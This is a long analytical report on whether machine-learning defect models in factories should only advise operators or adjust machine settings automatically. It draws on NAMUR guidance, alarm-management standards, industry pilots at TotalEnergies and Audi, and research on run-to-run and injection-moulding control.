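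These checks don't amount to human review. Pakala and Diedrich report that NE 178 calls for efforts to automate the acceptance step and avoid human involvement, so a plant could follow the procedure and still run a model in closed-loop control. The checks also show only that a request is permitted and feasible. A request to raise the barrel temperature could pass them all and still cause more defects.

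There is little evidence yet of how well the procedure works in production. Yokogawa, a maker of control systems, demonstrated three early versions in 2017 and 2018, all of which showed their results as guidance on the operator's screen. Yokogawa's *Verification of Request*, written later, says that the complete arrangement was still not in commercial use. NAMUR writes for process plants, so a moulding company would have to adapt the procedure to its machines.

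### Protections for software that changes settings

When a model can write to the control system, the plant needs protection against the model's errors and against failures elsewhere. NAMUR's November 2024 recommendation NE 194 covers connecting outside control software to a plant's control system. It specifies limits on values and their rate of change, checks for frozen data, a watchdog that detects when the outside software stops working, and procedures for switching that software on and off. The table applies these ideas to the moulding line, using example numbers, and adds separate safety equipment.

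| Protection | Example on the moulding line | Failure it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Upper and lower limits | The barrel setting must stay between 225 and 240 °C | A faulty calculation asks for 335 °C |
| Maximum size and rate of change | Each change is at most 2 °C, with at least ten minutes between changes | The setting jumps suddenly or swings back and forth |
| Check that data are fresh | The controller rejects requests based on readings more than 30 seconds old or on a sensor value that has stopped moving | The model reacts to conditions that no longer exist |
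| Return to the last approved settings | The barrel setting goes gradually back to 230 °C when the model's program stops | A crash leaves the machine at an unusual setting with nothing managing it |
| Manual switch | The operator can turn off the model's write access at the machine | The model keeps making harmful changes that pass the automatic checks |
| Safety functions on separate equipment | A switch on the guard door stops the mould from closing, whatever the model's program does | A software fault or an attacker disables the protection of people |

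The first five protections should operate in the control system as well as in the model's program, since a crashed program can't enforce its own limits. Separate safety equipment also helps against an attacker who gains write access, a danger that official security guidance addresses.

Software that limits the size of each change to a setting also needs fixed upper and lower limits. Coutinho and colleagues limited their software's suggestions to within 20% of the current value. Four 20% increases in a row would still more than double a setting (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). The researchers avoided this by also keeping each suggestion within a fixed range, based on the settings that had produced good panels.

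A check on the age of the data can also miss a broken sensor, because the sensor may keep sending the same value with a new timestamp. NE 194 therefore includes freeze times, which can catch a reading that stays unchanged for too long.

A sudden return to approved settings could disturb the process more than the fault did. If the model has raised the holding pressure and lowered the barrel temperature, restoring only one could leave the machine with an untested combination. NE 194 covers cases in which only part of the outside software is running, as well as the fallback when all of it stops.

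None of the automatic checks can detect a bad change within the permitted range. If the model wrongly raises the barrel temperature from 230 to 235 °C in small steps, every step passes the checks. Narrower limits would reduce the damage, but they would also reduce the benefit of correct changes.

### Competing with existing alarms

Advisory systems don't need these protections, but they do need the attention of operators who already have alarms to respond to. ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, defines an alarm as a signal of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response" (quoted in Siemens, 2021). If the operator doesn't need to respond, engineers should not set up an alarm.

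Under this definition, a forecast belongs among the alarms only if the operator can do something useful in time. A 24% risk that the operator can reduce by checking the dryer would qualify. If nobody on the shift can change the only contributing factor, the forecast could instead appear on a chart that process engineers look at later.

A target of about one alarm every ten minutes appears in ISA-18.2, its international counterpart IEC 62682, and EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of equipment users. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) explains that the target allows for the time an operator needs, around ten minutes, to assess a problem, correct it and see the readings recover before dealing with the next one. The guidance rates about two alarms in ten minutes as "sub-optimal" and more than two as "poor".

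At 2.6 alerts every ten minutes, the moulding line's defect model would be rated poor even with no other alarms. The rating boundaries are partly conventional, though. In a sample table from Emerson, action is needed only when there are more than three alarms every ten minutes.

With four such machines, the operator would get an average of 10.4 alerts every ten minutes. The IChemE guidance gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an alarm flood, in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage them. The flood ends only when the rate drops below five alarms in ten minutes. The target is to spend less than 1% of the time in a flood, but at this average rate the operator would be in one for most of the shift. Even if these figures were adapted to a moulding hall, a nearly continuous flood would probably still be unacceptable.

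Many control rooms had little room for extra alerts even before machine-learning forecasts added more. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005), a study of 37 operator consoles in refining and petrochemicals, found that about a third had less than one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation, and roughly another quarter had one or two. That leaves about 40% with more than two. Alarm systems may have improved since then.

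Engineers can manage forecasts and ordinary alarms together. OPC UA has a common format for alarms, and iTeh Standards' *April 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the format's latest edition draws on ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682. If forecast alerts use this format, the alarm system can rank them against other alarms and group alarms that share a cause. Operators can also temporarily hide, or "shelve", a nuisance alarm.

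A forecast doesn't always add to the number of alerts an operator receives. If it warns of an alarm and the operator prevents the problem, the forecast replaces the alarm. A defect forecast is less likely to replace an alarm, because a machine can make defective parts while all its readings are within their alarm limits.

### Forecasts in the control room at Port Arthur

In October 2024, the French energy company TotalEnergies and the automation company Honeywell began a pilot of software called Experion Operations Assistant at TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. The software shows forecasts of process alarms and other operating events on control-room screens, but it does not predict product defects.

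The pilot covers a delayed coker, which heats heavy oil residues to break them down into lighter products and solid coke. The coker's compressor runs on steam. If the steam pressure drops too far, the compressor can shut down, and the refinery may have to burn off gas in a flare. An early warning gives operators time to cut the steam supply to less important equipment.

Honeywell (2025) says the software forecast five potential events, on average 12 minutes before an alarm. The announcement doesn't give the number of false alarms or missed events, so it doesn't show how often operators could rely on a warning. Control Global's *Honeywell’s predictive AI proves itself at TotalEnergies* (2025) reports that the average was within the target of 10 to 15 minutes, but that steam predictions could benefit from 15 to 25 minutes of warning.

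Control Global's later article *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026) gives more detail about how operators used the system. Thomas Klein, a process control specialist at the refinery, reports that warnings came 10 to 18 minutes ahead and that operators had acted on at least two alerts. This is good evidence that operators found some warnings usable, but two alerts are far too few to establish how many shutdowns the system prevents.

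The figures come from Honeywell or from its customer's staff speaking at Honeywell events, and they aren't entirely consistent. Honeywell's article *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority* (Ford, 2026) gives the warning time as "up to 10 minutes", which can't be right if the average was 12. It presents Port Arthur as an early step towards systems that act on their own, such as one Honeywell has tried at a Borouge plant in Ruwais.

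The pilot also predicted the level in the drums where coke collects, to help operators decide when to switch between them. Klein reports an accuracy of 75%, but TotalEnergies did not keep this model because the decision also depended on conditions that the model did not cover. A defect model could fail similarly if it forecasts the risk correctly but leaves out information the operator needs to choose an action.

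TotalEnergies also tried to predict when coke buildup in the heater tubes would need removing. This model updates its forecast every two hours over a cycle of 28 to 30 days. Waiting for a person to review such a forecast does almost no harm, but a delay of a few minutes could use up much of the warning time before a drop in steam pressure.

The pilot has also tested guidance for the alarms that operators already receive. When an alarm sounds, the software shows what happened previously and which response worked best. TotalEnergies' experts checked and approved the guidance, which covers more than 300 measurement and control points on the coker. Klein says it is most valuable to new operators, since experienced ones can often anticipate an alarm from the state of the process. TotalEnergies was still evaluating it in 2026.

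## The case for leaving the decision with the operator

People who want to keep defect models advisory usually accept that the forecasts are useful, but they object to software changing a setting before someone who knows the machine has agreed. Emerson's *Industrial AI Is Improving Operator Decision‑Making Without Taking Control* (2026) argues that taking control away from operators "introduces unnecessary risk". Jung, the head of Bosch's factory-software business, writes in *Factory 2030 runs on more than code* (2025) that the most successful AI systems present options, show their logic and defer when their confidence is low.

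Emerson sells control systems and Jung's company sells AI software to factories, so both have a commercial interest in reassuring operators and their managers, although that doesn't make their reasons wrong.

### Knowledge that no sensor records

An operator on the moulding line might hear a pump labouring, smell overheated plastic or know that a colleague has just cleaned the mould. If none of this reaches the data archive, the model can't use it.

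3D Printing Journal's *Operator vs. algorithm* describes a hypothetical case in which software proposes how to position an aerospace part in a printer so that the part needs as little supporting material as possible. The calculations are correct, but an experienced operator sees that an important surface would fall in a zone where this printer has shown slight density deviations for months. The operator knows this from handling three complaints about the same fault. The software can't account for the pattern because nobody recorded it.

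The example is invented, so it doesn't show how often such knowledge matters. The three customer complaints in it would normally leave records, so software could find the pattern too if the company linked each complaint to the printer and the position of the part. Some knowledge that seems to exist only in an operator's head is probably in the company's files, in a form that an ordinary defect model can't use.

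### What language models can learn from notes and logs

Language models can read free text, which weakens the argument for leaving decisions with operators because of their unrecorded knowledge. *AI @ Audi* (Kühne, 2026) describes a chat system for Audi's maintenance staff that draws on shift logs, maintenance plans and equipment documents. The system is meant to help staff at any level of experience fix faults quickly.

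Bosch's *Hannover Messe 2026* (2026), a press release for an industrial trade fair, promotes AI that records experienced workers' knowledge before they retire. A companion release describes an AI agent that checks the manuals and the shift log before telling a worker how to repair a machine. The agent then documents the solution and passes it on to other plants with the same machinery.

These systems help with repairs and do not forecast defects. But a language model could turn a note such as "dryer filter clogged again" into an extra input for the moulding line's defect model. Engineers would need to test whether this input improves forecasts for later production.

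Adding maintenance information doesn't always help. In an earlier master's thesis on the Swedish foundry, *Analyzing Critical Process Parameters Influencing Product Quality Defects using Machine Learning*, Rajasekaran (2023) combined process data with maintenance records and concluded that maintenance had no discernible effect on product quality. This is weak evidence about language models because the records covered the number, type and length of breakdowns, not what the maintenance staff had noticed, and the thesis's models were too inaccurate to rule out a real effect.

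A language model also can't use observations that operators don't write down. Operators record what seems important at the time, which may not include a faint smell or an odd noise. Notes can arrive too late as well. If the operator writes up the log at the end of an eight-hour shift, the moulding line has already made 1,920 parts. Voice entry could shorten the delay, and microphones or cameras could pick up some of what operators hear and see, but someone has to decide in advance what to capture.

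Reliability is another concern. Hoang, Matthiessen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture* that off-the-shelf language models can invent facts and reason inconsistently about numbers. Their system avoids much of the inconsistent numerical reasoning by leaving calculations to conventional software, and it links its recommendations to their sources so that a person can check them. Better engineering can reduce these problems, but missing observations would limit even a perfect language model.

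The argument from unrecorded knowledge therefore still holds for what operators have just observed and for what they have never put into words, but it is much weaker for anything in the plant's files.

Even where the argument holds, an operator may not need to approve every change. They could press a button to report a new delivery of granules, or pause automatic adjustments until the machine settles. But people don't always realise that they know something relevant. An operator may remember the new delivery only when they are asked to approve a rise in temperature and think it looks wrong.

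### Why a wrong change can cost more than a wrong warning

Suppose a faulty moisture sensor leads the software to change the barrel temperature, and the defect rate on the moulding line rises from 2% to 30%. If a laboratory test reveals the problem after four hours, the line will have made 960 parts, including about 269 more defective ones than usual. At 20 euros each, the extra defective parts cost about 5,400 euros. If responding to a false alarm costs 2 euros, this one bad change costs as much as about 2,700 false alarms.

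In the earlier example, responding to every alert gained the factory about 7 euros an hour. At that rate, the factory would need a month of round-the-clock production to earn back the loss. If automatic changes cost nothing, the gain would be 38 euros an hour and the factory would need about six days.

Hoang and colleagues describe a similar risk in machining titanium rotor blades. A blade can have the wrong shape because the cutter strayed from its path, the tool wore down or the blade bent under the cutting force. Each cause needs a different correction. If engineers or software identify the wrong cause, the correction can lead to scrap, rework, tool damage and delays.

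The team's software checks each proposed correction against physical and safety limits before showing it to a person for approval. The researchers tried it with data from 16 blades. In simulation, the proposed corrections reduced errors over most of the blade from around a hundredth of an inch to around a thousandth. The result is encouraging for the software, but a simulation of the corrections can't measure how many bad proposals a human reviewer would catch.

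The comparison between a wrong change and a wrong warning also assumes that the operator recognises bad advice. An operator who follows a wrong recommendation causes the same extra defects, about 269, as a wrong automatic change. Review helps only when the operator refuses the wrong change, and how often that happens has to be measured.

The damage also depends on how quickly the factory discovers the mistake. If a camera could detect the defect as soon as the mould opened, the software might reverse the change after ten minutes. By then the line would have made 40 parts, and the extra defects would have cost about 224 euros. The case for human approval is therefore stronger for faults that only a laboratory can find than for faults that are visible immediately.

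### A weak model in a foundry

A model can be too inaccurate for automatic control and still help an operator decide what to check. In Rajasekaran's thesis, the models identified faulty sand cores with 66.2% accuracy for one core-making machine and 56% for the other, compared with about 50% for guessing. The company's experts still judged this satisfactory for helping operators decide which cores to remove by hand before casting.

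The thesis reports that, for blow holes, which are gas bubbles in the metal, the model caught 64% of the cores that led to the defect and correctly passed 65% of the good ones. If 20 of every 1,000 cores would cause a blow hole, the model would flag about 13 of them and 343 good cores. A machine that discarded every flagged core would throw away about 27 good cores for each bad one.

An inspector could use the same forecasts with much less waste. The foundry's workers already inspect the cores, and they could spend longer on the flagged ones. In this example, 3.6% of the flagged cores would be faulty, compared with 2% of all cores. This modest improvement helps only if the inspector can tell which flagged cores are bad. Inspectors can see a crack, but they may not be able to see the condition that will cause a gas bubble.

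The experts' approval is also an opinion about a model that the foundry had not deployed. Rajasekaran recommends running the model alongside manual inspection at first, and relying less on inspection only after the forecasts have matched real outcomes. That is sensible advice for a weak model, but it is not a reason to keep a much better model advisory permanently.

### Who answers for a bad batch

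Changing a setting often involves a trade-off. A hotter barrel, for example, might reduce warping but lengthen the cooling time, which could make the line miss a delivery. 3D Printing Journal argues that people should make such trade-offs, including those between quality and delivery time, because responsibility needs "an identifiable owner". Jung also asks who is responsible when an AI agent makes a mistake, but doesn't answer the question.

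A process engineer who approves the model and sets its permitted range can answer for the changes it makes within that range, so the operator doesn't have to. Factories already work this way with machine controllers. If a controller's program overheats the barrel, the company doesn't blame the operator for not approving each heater adjustment.

Asking for operators' approval can leave them to blame for decisions they had no real opportunity to make. An operator in charge of four moulding machines, each with about 16 alerts an hour, would have less than a minute for each alert and often no way to check the forecast. The argument from responsibility is more convincing when the operator has time, relevant information and the authority to refuse. Laws or customers may still require a person's approval even when the operator lacks these.

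### How write access increases the damage

A model with write access can leave the machine at a bad setting if it fails, whereas an operator whose advisory model crashes loses only a forecast. Write access also gives attackers another possible route to the machine. In *Wenn KI die Fabrik öffnet*, an article in the German engineering newspaper VDI nachrichten, Ciupek (2026) warns that AI brings new cloud connections and that old security gaps in factory control technology are becoming a risk.

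A central model can also repeat one mistake on many machines. If a faulty update made the bad temperature change on 20 moulding lines, the loss would be about 108,000 euros, instead of 5,400 on one line. If the model only advised operators, the loss would be that large only if the operators of all 20 lines accepted the bad advice.

Engineers can reduce these risks without limiting the model to giving advice. Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes a safety architecture that the German research institute developed for Hitachi so that companies can safely build AI-based control into industrial robots. Refusing to let software adapt a machine also has drawbacks. The institute points out that most manufacturing robots follow fixed programs and can't compensate for variations in material, which leads to costly variations in quality and to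 downtime.

Limiting a robot's movements is easier than guaranteeing good parts. Safety equipment can stop an arm from entering an area where people work, but a change that keeps a machine's settings within their limits can still produce bad parts.

Advisory systems can also be attacked. Someone who can alter the forecasts might persuade an operator to make a harmful change. Keeping the decision with the operator gives the factory another chance to stop the attack, but only if the operator has some independent way of noticing that the advice is wrong.

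### Acceptance and skill

Manufacturers have a practical reason to leave operators in charge: operators can defeat a system they dislike by ignoring it, switching it off or entering careless reasons for their decisions. Smart Industry's *Inside the rise of manufacturing ‘co-intelligence’ in real factory operations* argues that adoption depends on convincing people that AI is a capable teammate and not a "black-box replacement".

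Kühne lists concerns, acceptance and explainability among the challenges of introducing AI at Audi. The company holds one-day workshops in which data specialists and production departments look for uses for AI together. In Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Audi makes a quantum leap in AI for quality*, Henning Löser, who runs Audi's Production Lab, says AI robotics is meant to empower people, not replace them. He includes automating monotonous or physically demanding tasks in this, so he treats automation and support for workers as compatible.

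These views come from managers and the trade press, so they are weak evidence of what operators want. Some operators might welcome automatic correction if the alternative is 16 alerts an hour, 12 of them false alarms. Acceptance of a system also doesn't show that it improves quality, because people can be comfortable with a tool that makes no difference.

A related argument is that operators learn by making decisions. 3D Printing Journal warns that people who click "approve" without understanding why will not develop the knowledge they need to spot future problems. It compares this with Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the crew lost control. Moulding operators are in a much easier position because they can usually stop the machine and call an engineer.

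The argument about skill also counts against some advisory systems. An operator who only confirms changes suggested on a screen may learn as little as one who watches automatic control. By this reasoning, warnings that leave the operator to find the cause are better, even though they take more time and lead to more mistakes while the operator is learning.

### Audi's ProcessGuardAIn

Audi is developing an advisory system called ProcessGuardAIn and has piloted it in the paint shop at its Neckarsulm plant in Germany. Audi describes two uses. One is to optimise chemical dosage in pretreatment, which cleans the car body and prepares the metal for paint. The other is to detect anomalies in cathodic dip coating, where the body sits in a bath of paint and an electric current deposits a protective layer on it.

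The software monitors machine and sensor data in real time and "informs the experts" when it finds an anomaly. It is unclear whether these experts are line operators, process engineers or both. In later stages, Audi plans to add recommendations and an app that guides employees through the solution step by step. According to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions, the app will use agentic AI, which can plan and carry out several steps towards a goal.

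Audi planned to introduce ProcessGuardAIn into series production in the second quarter of 2026, but does not appear to have publicly confirmed that it did. It also has not given figures for false alarms or prevented defects, so the pilot shows how a large manufacturer divides the work between software and staff, but not how well that division performs.

Kühne's slides describe an anomaly score that combines all the monitored signals and compares a machine with its normal behaviour. Possible causes of a high score include broken tools and growing equipment problems, but also routine maintenance and deliberate changes to a program. Unlike a risk forecast, the score shows only that something is unusual, so someone still has to find out whether it threatens quality. This is a good reason to keep an anomaly detector advisory until it can reliably distinguish a fault from planned work.

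Audi, however, treats advice as a step towards autonomous control. Kühne presents a roadmap with seven milestones towards a "self regulating paintshop". It begins with automatic data collection, continues with process monitoring, help with finding causes, and preventive control, and ends with autonomous process control.

Audi is also testing AI on a dryer in the Neckarsulm paint shop. To save energy, it has been connecting the temperature and air volume controllers to an AI system, so that the dryer responds faster to changes in line speed. Audi planned to run the test until summer 2026. The paint shop is therefore using AI for advice on some processes while moving towards automatic control of another.

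### Have manufacturers ruled out automatic tuning?

A company that uses a model only to advise operators may object to automatic control in principle, or it may not trust the model yet. One test is whether the company would still refuse automatic control if the model consistently made better decisions than its operators. The arguments from unrecorded knowledge and costly mistakes would then be much weaker, but an argument that a person must always take responsibility would still apply.

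Few manufacturers, if any, seem to have publicly ruled out automatic tuning of process settings. Refusals may be more common than the public record suggests, since companies have little reason to publish their internal rules. Some companies keep models advisory because changing a validated process would require new approval, which is a practical obstacle rather than an objection to automatic control.

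The central principle of Bosch's AI code, according to the company's *In brief*, is that "AI decisions that affect people should not be made without a human arbiter." RCR Wireless' *Humans should be arbiters of AI decisions* (2020) reported the code as setting "red lines" for industrial AI. Bosch's reasons are that AI should be a tool for people and that customers should be able to trust its products.

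However, the code allows three arrangements. Under "human in command", people use AI only as a tool and decide what to do with its results. Under "human in the loop", they can directly influence or change its decisions. Under "human on the loop", people define the relevant parameters during design and delegate the decisions to the AI product, though anyone affected can ask for a review afterwards.

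RCR Wireless quotes Bosch's example of an "on the loop" system, emergency braking, where nobody can intervene in the decision itself. This differs from the usual meaning of the term. Under Bosch's definition, software that adjusted a barrel temperature within limits set by engineers would be on the loop even if nobody were watching.

The central principle also may not cover such an adjustment, because a barrel temperature affects people only indirectly. Bosch does say more broadly that humans should retain control over any decisions its AI products make, but it applies this to all three arrangements, including the one that delegates decisions to software.

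Bosch's recent statements point towards more automatic action. When the company announced its factory agents in 2026, it said they can initiate solutions to prevent a major breakdown. Jung uses the heading "Human on the loop, by design" and writes that operators remain in control, yet he also praises a scheduling agent that can rearrange shifts and reassign workers. Such changes affect people much more directly than a change of barrel temperature, so Bosch's code seems to give a stronger reason for human review of the schedule than of the machine setting.

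Emerson also opposes taking control from operators for now, but describes full autonomy as "a longer-term goal". The product it promotes, Ovation Virtual Advisor, answers questions and helps operators troubleshoot the control system without changing the control logic. It doesn't forecast product defects, so its usefulness is only indirect evidence for keeping a defect model advisory.

*KI in der Industrie* (Ciupek, 2026), an article about where industrial managers see uses and limits for AI, includes a firmer limit. According to a caption, AI may only support people in safety-critical processes. This would rule out automatic control where a mistake could injure someone, but many quality adjustments carry no such danger, so a manufacturer could accept the rule and still let a model change the barrel temperature by two degrees.

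## The case for letting the model adjust the process

Supporters of automatic adjustment argue that operators respond to forecasts slowly and inconsistently. Software can correct a setting within one production cycle, applies the same rule on every shift, and can search through more combinations of settings than a person can keep in mind. Supporters see advising operators as a stage for checking the model, and believe that a factory that stops there gives up part of the benefit.

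Companies that sell automation make strong claims about operators' limits. *Honeywell Technologies CEO says 50 years of automation have gotten too complex* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the view of the company's head, Vimal Kapur, that people can no longer keep up with the exceptions in places such as refineries and hospitals. *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (Control Global, 2026) covers a talk by Colin Hams, a Honeywell manager, who said that plants' performance varies by 10% to 25% between shifts and that operators can actively monitor only three to five items during a start-up or an abnormal event. Honeywell sells software meant to solve these problems, and the figures come without a supporting study. Chip factories offer better evidence because they have let software correct settings for decades.

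### Run-to-run control in chip making

Chipmakers build circuits on thin silicon discs, called wafers, in hundreds of steps, such as depositing a film or polishing it flat. Each machine follows a recipe, which is its list of settings for a run of one wafer or a batch. The results drift as parts wear and residue builds up. In run-to-run control, software compares the measured result of one run with the target and corrects the recipe for the next, without needing anyone to approve each correction.

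*How Smart Manufacturing Can Help Combat the COVID-19 Pandemic* distinguishes two forms of automatic control. A feedback controller uses the previous run's result to change the settings for the next run. A feed-forward controller uses a measurement from a wafer's previous step to adjust the next step for that wafer. If a film comes out too thick, a feedback controller shortens the deposition for the next wafer, while a feed-forward controller polishes the thick wafer for longer.

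The classic feedback method is the exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA. Suppose the film's thickness *y* depends on the deposition time *u* as

y = a + b·u

where *b* is the growth rate, which engineers know, and *a* is an offset that drifts. After each run the software updates its estimate of the offset, and then chooses the time that should hit the target *T*:

a(new) = λ·(y − b·u) + (1 − λ)·a(old)

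u(next) = (T − a(new)) / b

The weight λ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the latest deviation from target that the software adds to its estimate of the offset. If the target is 100 nanometres, the growth rate is 2 nanometres a second and the estimated offset is zero, the recipe runs for 50 seconds. Suppose the film comes out at 104 nanometres. With λ = 0.3, the software raises its estimate of the offset to 1.2 nanometres and shortens the next run to 49.4 seconds. If the real offset stays at 4 nanometres, the next film is 2.8 nanometres too thick, the one after that about 2.0, and the error keeps shrinking by 30% a run.

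Correcting the whole error at once would be faster if the offset had really moved. If the errors were purely random, full correction would double the variance, as it does when an operator corrects for the full error on every part, while a 30% correction would raise it by only about 18%. Much of the skill in designing such a controller is therefore in keeping its corrections small enough.

*Toward Intelligent Chemical Mechanical Polishing*, a review of wafer polishing, describes these methods as widely adopted in semiconductor manufacturing. It also says that engineers have to assume what form the disturbances take and tune the weights by hand, which works less well when a process is strongly nonlinear or changes over time. Researchers have turned to neural networks for such processes, so machine learning extends a practice that chipmakers already trust.

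Semiconductor Digest's *Factory-wide run-to-run process control* also makes a stronger case for treating shifts uniformly than Honeywell's sales talk does. It describes how, under manual control, people on different shifts try to compensate for each other's adjustments and add more variation. A single controller that records every correction avoids this.

Another article in Semiconductor Digest reports results for overlay, the alignment of one printed layer of a chip with the layer below. In one factory, automatic control cut rework by about 75% and process engineering effort by half, and improved Cpk by 40%. Cpk is the distance from the process average to the nearer tolerance limit, divided by three standard deviations, so a higher value means fewer parts outside the limits. The controller could adjust roughly 15,000 parameters across several machines, masks and layers, too many for any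 team of operators to sensibly approve changes one at a time.

Overlay is a favourable case, though. The factory can measure the alignment soon after printing, and workers can often strip off a badly aligned layer and print it again before the error becomes permanent. A moulding company that finds warped parts four hours later has neither advantage.

### Predicting a measurement instead of taking it

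Run-to-run control needs a measurement, and measuring every wafer would take too long. In virtual metrology, a model learns from the wafers that the factory does measure, then uses the machine's sensor readings to predict the results for the others. *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2026) lists film thickness and the depth of an etched groove among the usual targets.

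The memory-chip maker SK hynix (2023) began using virtual metrology in mass production in December 2022, starting with film deposition. The software, Panoptes VM, predicts a film's thickness and refractive index from readings such as chamber pressure, temperature and gas flow. After the company fed these predictions to its process control system, variability fell by an average of 21.5%. Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Introduces AI-Based Semiconductor Measurement Achievements with Gauss Labs* later reported an improvement of about 29%, by which time the software had processed more than 50 million wafers.

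A 21.5% reduction can matter a great deal. If it refers to the standard deviation, and the tolerance limits were three standard deviations from the average, the share of films outside the limits would fall from 0.27% to about 0.013%. If it refers to the variance, the share would fall only to about 0.07%. SK hynix doesn't say which it means, and it reports a better yield without giving a number. It also invested in Gauss Labs, which makes the software, so it has a reason to present the results favorably.

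Even so, this is the best large-scale example of machine-learning quality predictions helping to adjust machine settings, though it doesn't compare software with people. SK hynix attributes the gain to controlling each wafer individually, which became possible only once there was a prediction for each one. Where software already makes the corrections, better predictions improve them directly, and an approval step would have to handle more than one wafer a second.

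Prediction models must be updated because the process changes. SK hynix's engineers describe gradual drift as equipment ages and sudden shifts after maintenance, both of which make an old model inaccurate. Panoptes VM updates itself to follow these changes. In *A Comparative Study of Semiconductor Virtual Metrology Methods and Novel Algorithmic Framework*, Han, Miller and colleagues propose a model that starts from few measurements, adapts as new ones arrive and estimates its own uncertainty. The model is part of a framework for deciding when to take a real measurement, but a controller could also use the uncertainty estimate to make smaller corrections when the prediction is less certain.

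Virtual metrology is also easier to use for automatic control than a defect model. If the predicted thickness is 104 nanometres and the target is 100, the difference shows which way to correct and roughly how far. A forecast of defect risk doesn't show either, so software that uses one to adjust a moulding machine also needs models of how each setting changes the part.

### A closed loop for injection moulding

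Saeidi Aminabadi and colleagues built such models for the automatic moulding cell in Austria, which made a curved, glossy black part about 120 mm long. Four sensors in the mould recorded pressure and melt temperature. The researchers added readings from the machine, the granule dryer and the mould's temperature control units, plus air temperature and humidity from three places around the cell.

A robot took every part out of the mould and weighed it on a scale accurate to a thousandth of a gram. It then carried the part to a station that measured its length and took 250 to 300 pictures of its surface. A neural network used the pictures to score the surface from 0 to 1, based on flow lines, streaks and sink marks (shallow dents where the plastic has shrunk).

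To train the models, the researchers ran 56 experiments with different settings and produced about 2,500 parts. Five neural networks predicted the surface score, weight, dimensions and two sets of sensor readings from the machine settings and the conditions in the hall. Three more models, each combining many decision trees, predicted each part's quality from the sensor readings taken during its cycle.

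After each part, the controller applied this rule:

1. If the measured quality is within the tolerance, leave the settings alone.
2. If it is outside, check whether the settings have changed within a minimum number of cycles. If they have, wait.
3. If the measurement is far from the model's prediction, warn the user that an outside factor may be affecting quality.
4. Run the models on every permitted combination of settings, and write the combination with the best predicted result to the machine.

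The search in the last step was fast enough because the controller could change only the injection speed and the holding pressure, which packs more melt into the mould as the part shrinks. In one test, the controller could also change the mould temperature.

The researchers then disturbed the process by hand. For the surface tests, they cut the injection speed and holding pressure and set the controller to restore a score of at least 0.6. It detected each disturbance within two cycles, but needed up to three more to measure the effect of its correction because other parts were already in the mould or at the measuring stations. It reached the target score with the melt at 250 and 255 °C but corrected too little at 245 °C.

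The target length was 120 mm, with a tolerance of ±0.025 mm. The controller brought the parts back within tolerance, although a minimum of three cycles between changes seemed too few. When the researchers let it adjust the mould temperature, which responds slowly, they raised the minimum to ten.

Some of these tests were easier than a real fault. When the researchers lowered the holding pressure, the controller could fix the problem by raising it again. In production, the cause is more often something the controller can't reverse, such as a new delivery of granules. The tests in which the researchers raised the melt temperature are more convincing, because the controller could not change that temperature. It still kept the length within tolerance by adjusting other settings.

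Regression models fitted to the experiments explained about 99% of the variation in weight and length but only about 70% of the variation in the surface score, and the controller's one clear failure was in surface quality. A factory could reasonably automate the control of length while leaving surface faults to an operator.

The system was an early demonstration on one part, one machine and one plastic. The researchers didn't compare it with an operator or report how much scrap it saved. It adjusted the process only when a real measurement was out of tolerance, and used its predictions to choose the correction. The researchers suggest that later versions could drop the measurements and rely on the models, which would make the cell much cheaper but would remove the check that caught the failure at 245 °C.

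### Choosing settings for recycled plastic

Recycled plastic is a strong candidate for automatic adjustment because it varies so much between deliveries. In *Machine Learning-Based Process Control for Injection Molding of Recycled Polypropylene* (2025), Krantz, Licata and colleagues tested five blends, and the runniest flowed ten times as easily as the stiffest. They trained three kinds of model on 80 samples from four blends and held out 20 samples of the fifth, whose flow was in the middle of the range.

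The models first predicted quality from the material and the settings. For parts moulded with the shorter filling time, the simpler regression models predicted weight, stretch at breaking and yield stress (the load at which the plastic deforms permanently) to within 5%, and the neural network predicted them to within 10%. Predictions of stiffness were less accurate.

The researchers then reversed the problem, searching 638 combinations of pressure and filling time for the one whose predicted quality best matched a desired value. The suggested settings differed by 3% to 25% from those that had actually produced the parts with that quality. This isn't necessarily a failure, since different settings can produce equally good parts. To check, the researchers moulded new samples in four runs with the suggested settings. The yield stress was below the target each time, by up to about 6%.

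This result is encouraging for a model trained on 80 samples, but it may be partly due to the plastic. The researchers themselves take it as a sign that the material reaches similar strength under different settings, in which case even mediocre settings would have come close. Comparing the model's settings with random ones from the same range would have shown how much the model contributed.

Krantz and colleagues call their method closed-loop control, but they calculated the settings offline and did not feed the new results back. *Liquid Silicone Rubber Injection Molding*, a review of a related process, reserves the term for systems that adjust the process by a defined rule and use later measurements to guide the next adjustment. By that standard, the Austrian cell was a closed loop and the recycled-plastic study was a test of recommendations.

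### Automatic correction within a band

Moulding companies can already buy a simpler kind of automatic correction, activeMeltControl, which the machine maker Sumitomo (SHI) Demag introduced in 2023. According to Plastics Technology's *Adaptive, Automatic Process Control for Injection Molding*, it compensates for differences in the weight of plastic injected, which can arise from a new batch of material, recycled content or uneven drying. The user switches it on with one click and it runs in the background.

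Interplas Insights reports that the software controls only the holding pressure and the switchover position, the point at which the machine stops filling the mould and starts holding it under pressure. When a monitored value drifts towards a tolerance limit, the software corrects it. The user sets both the tolerance limit and how far the correction can go. A plastics supplier quoted in the article says that on ordinary machines, by contrast, a setter has to adjust the process by hand when using recycled material.

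Smart Molding describes a similar function from Sumitomo's competitor KraussMaffei. The function measures how easily the melt flows and moves the switchover point in every cycle to keep the weight constant. *Development of a Control System for a Hydraulic Injection Molding Machine* (Shinpuku, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a controller that learns from repeated cycles how to make the machine follow its intended injection speed more closely, but does not choose that speed.

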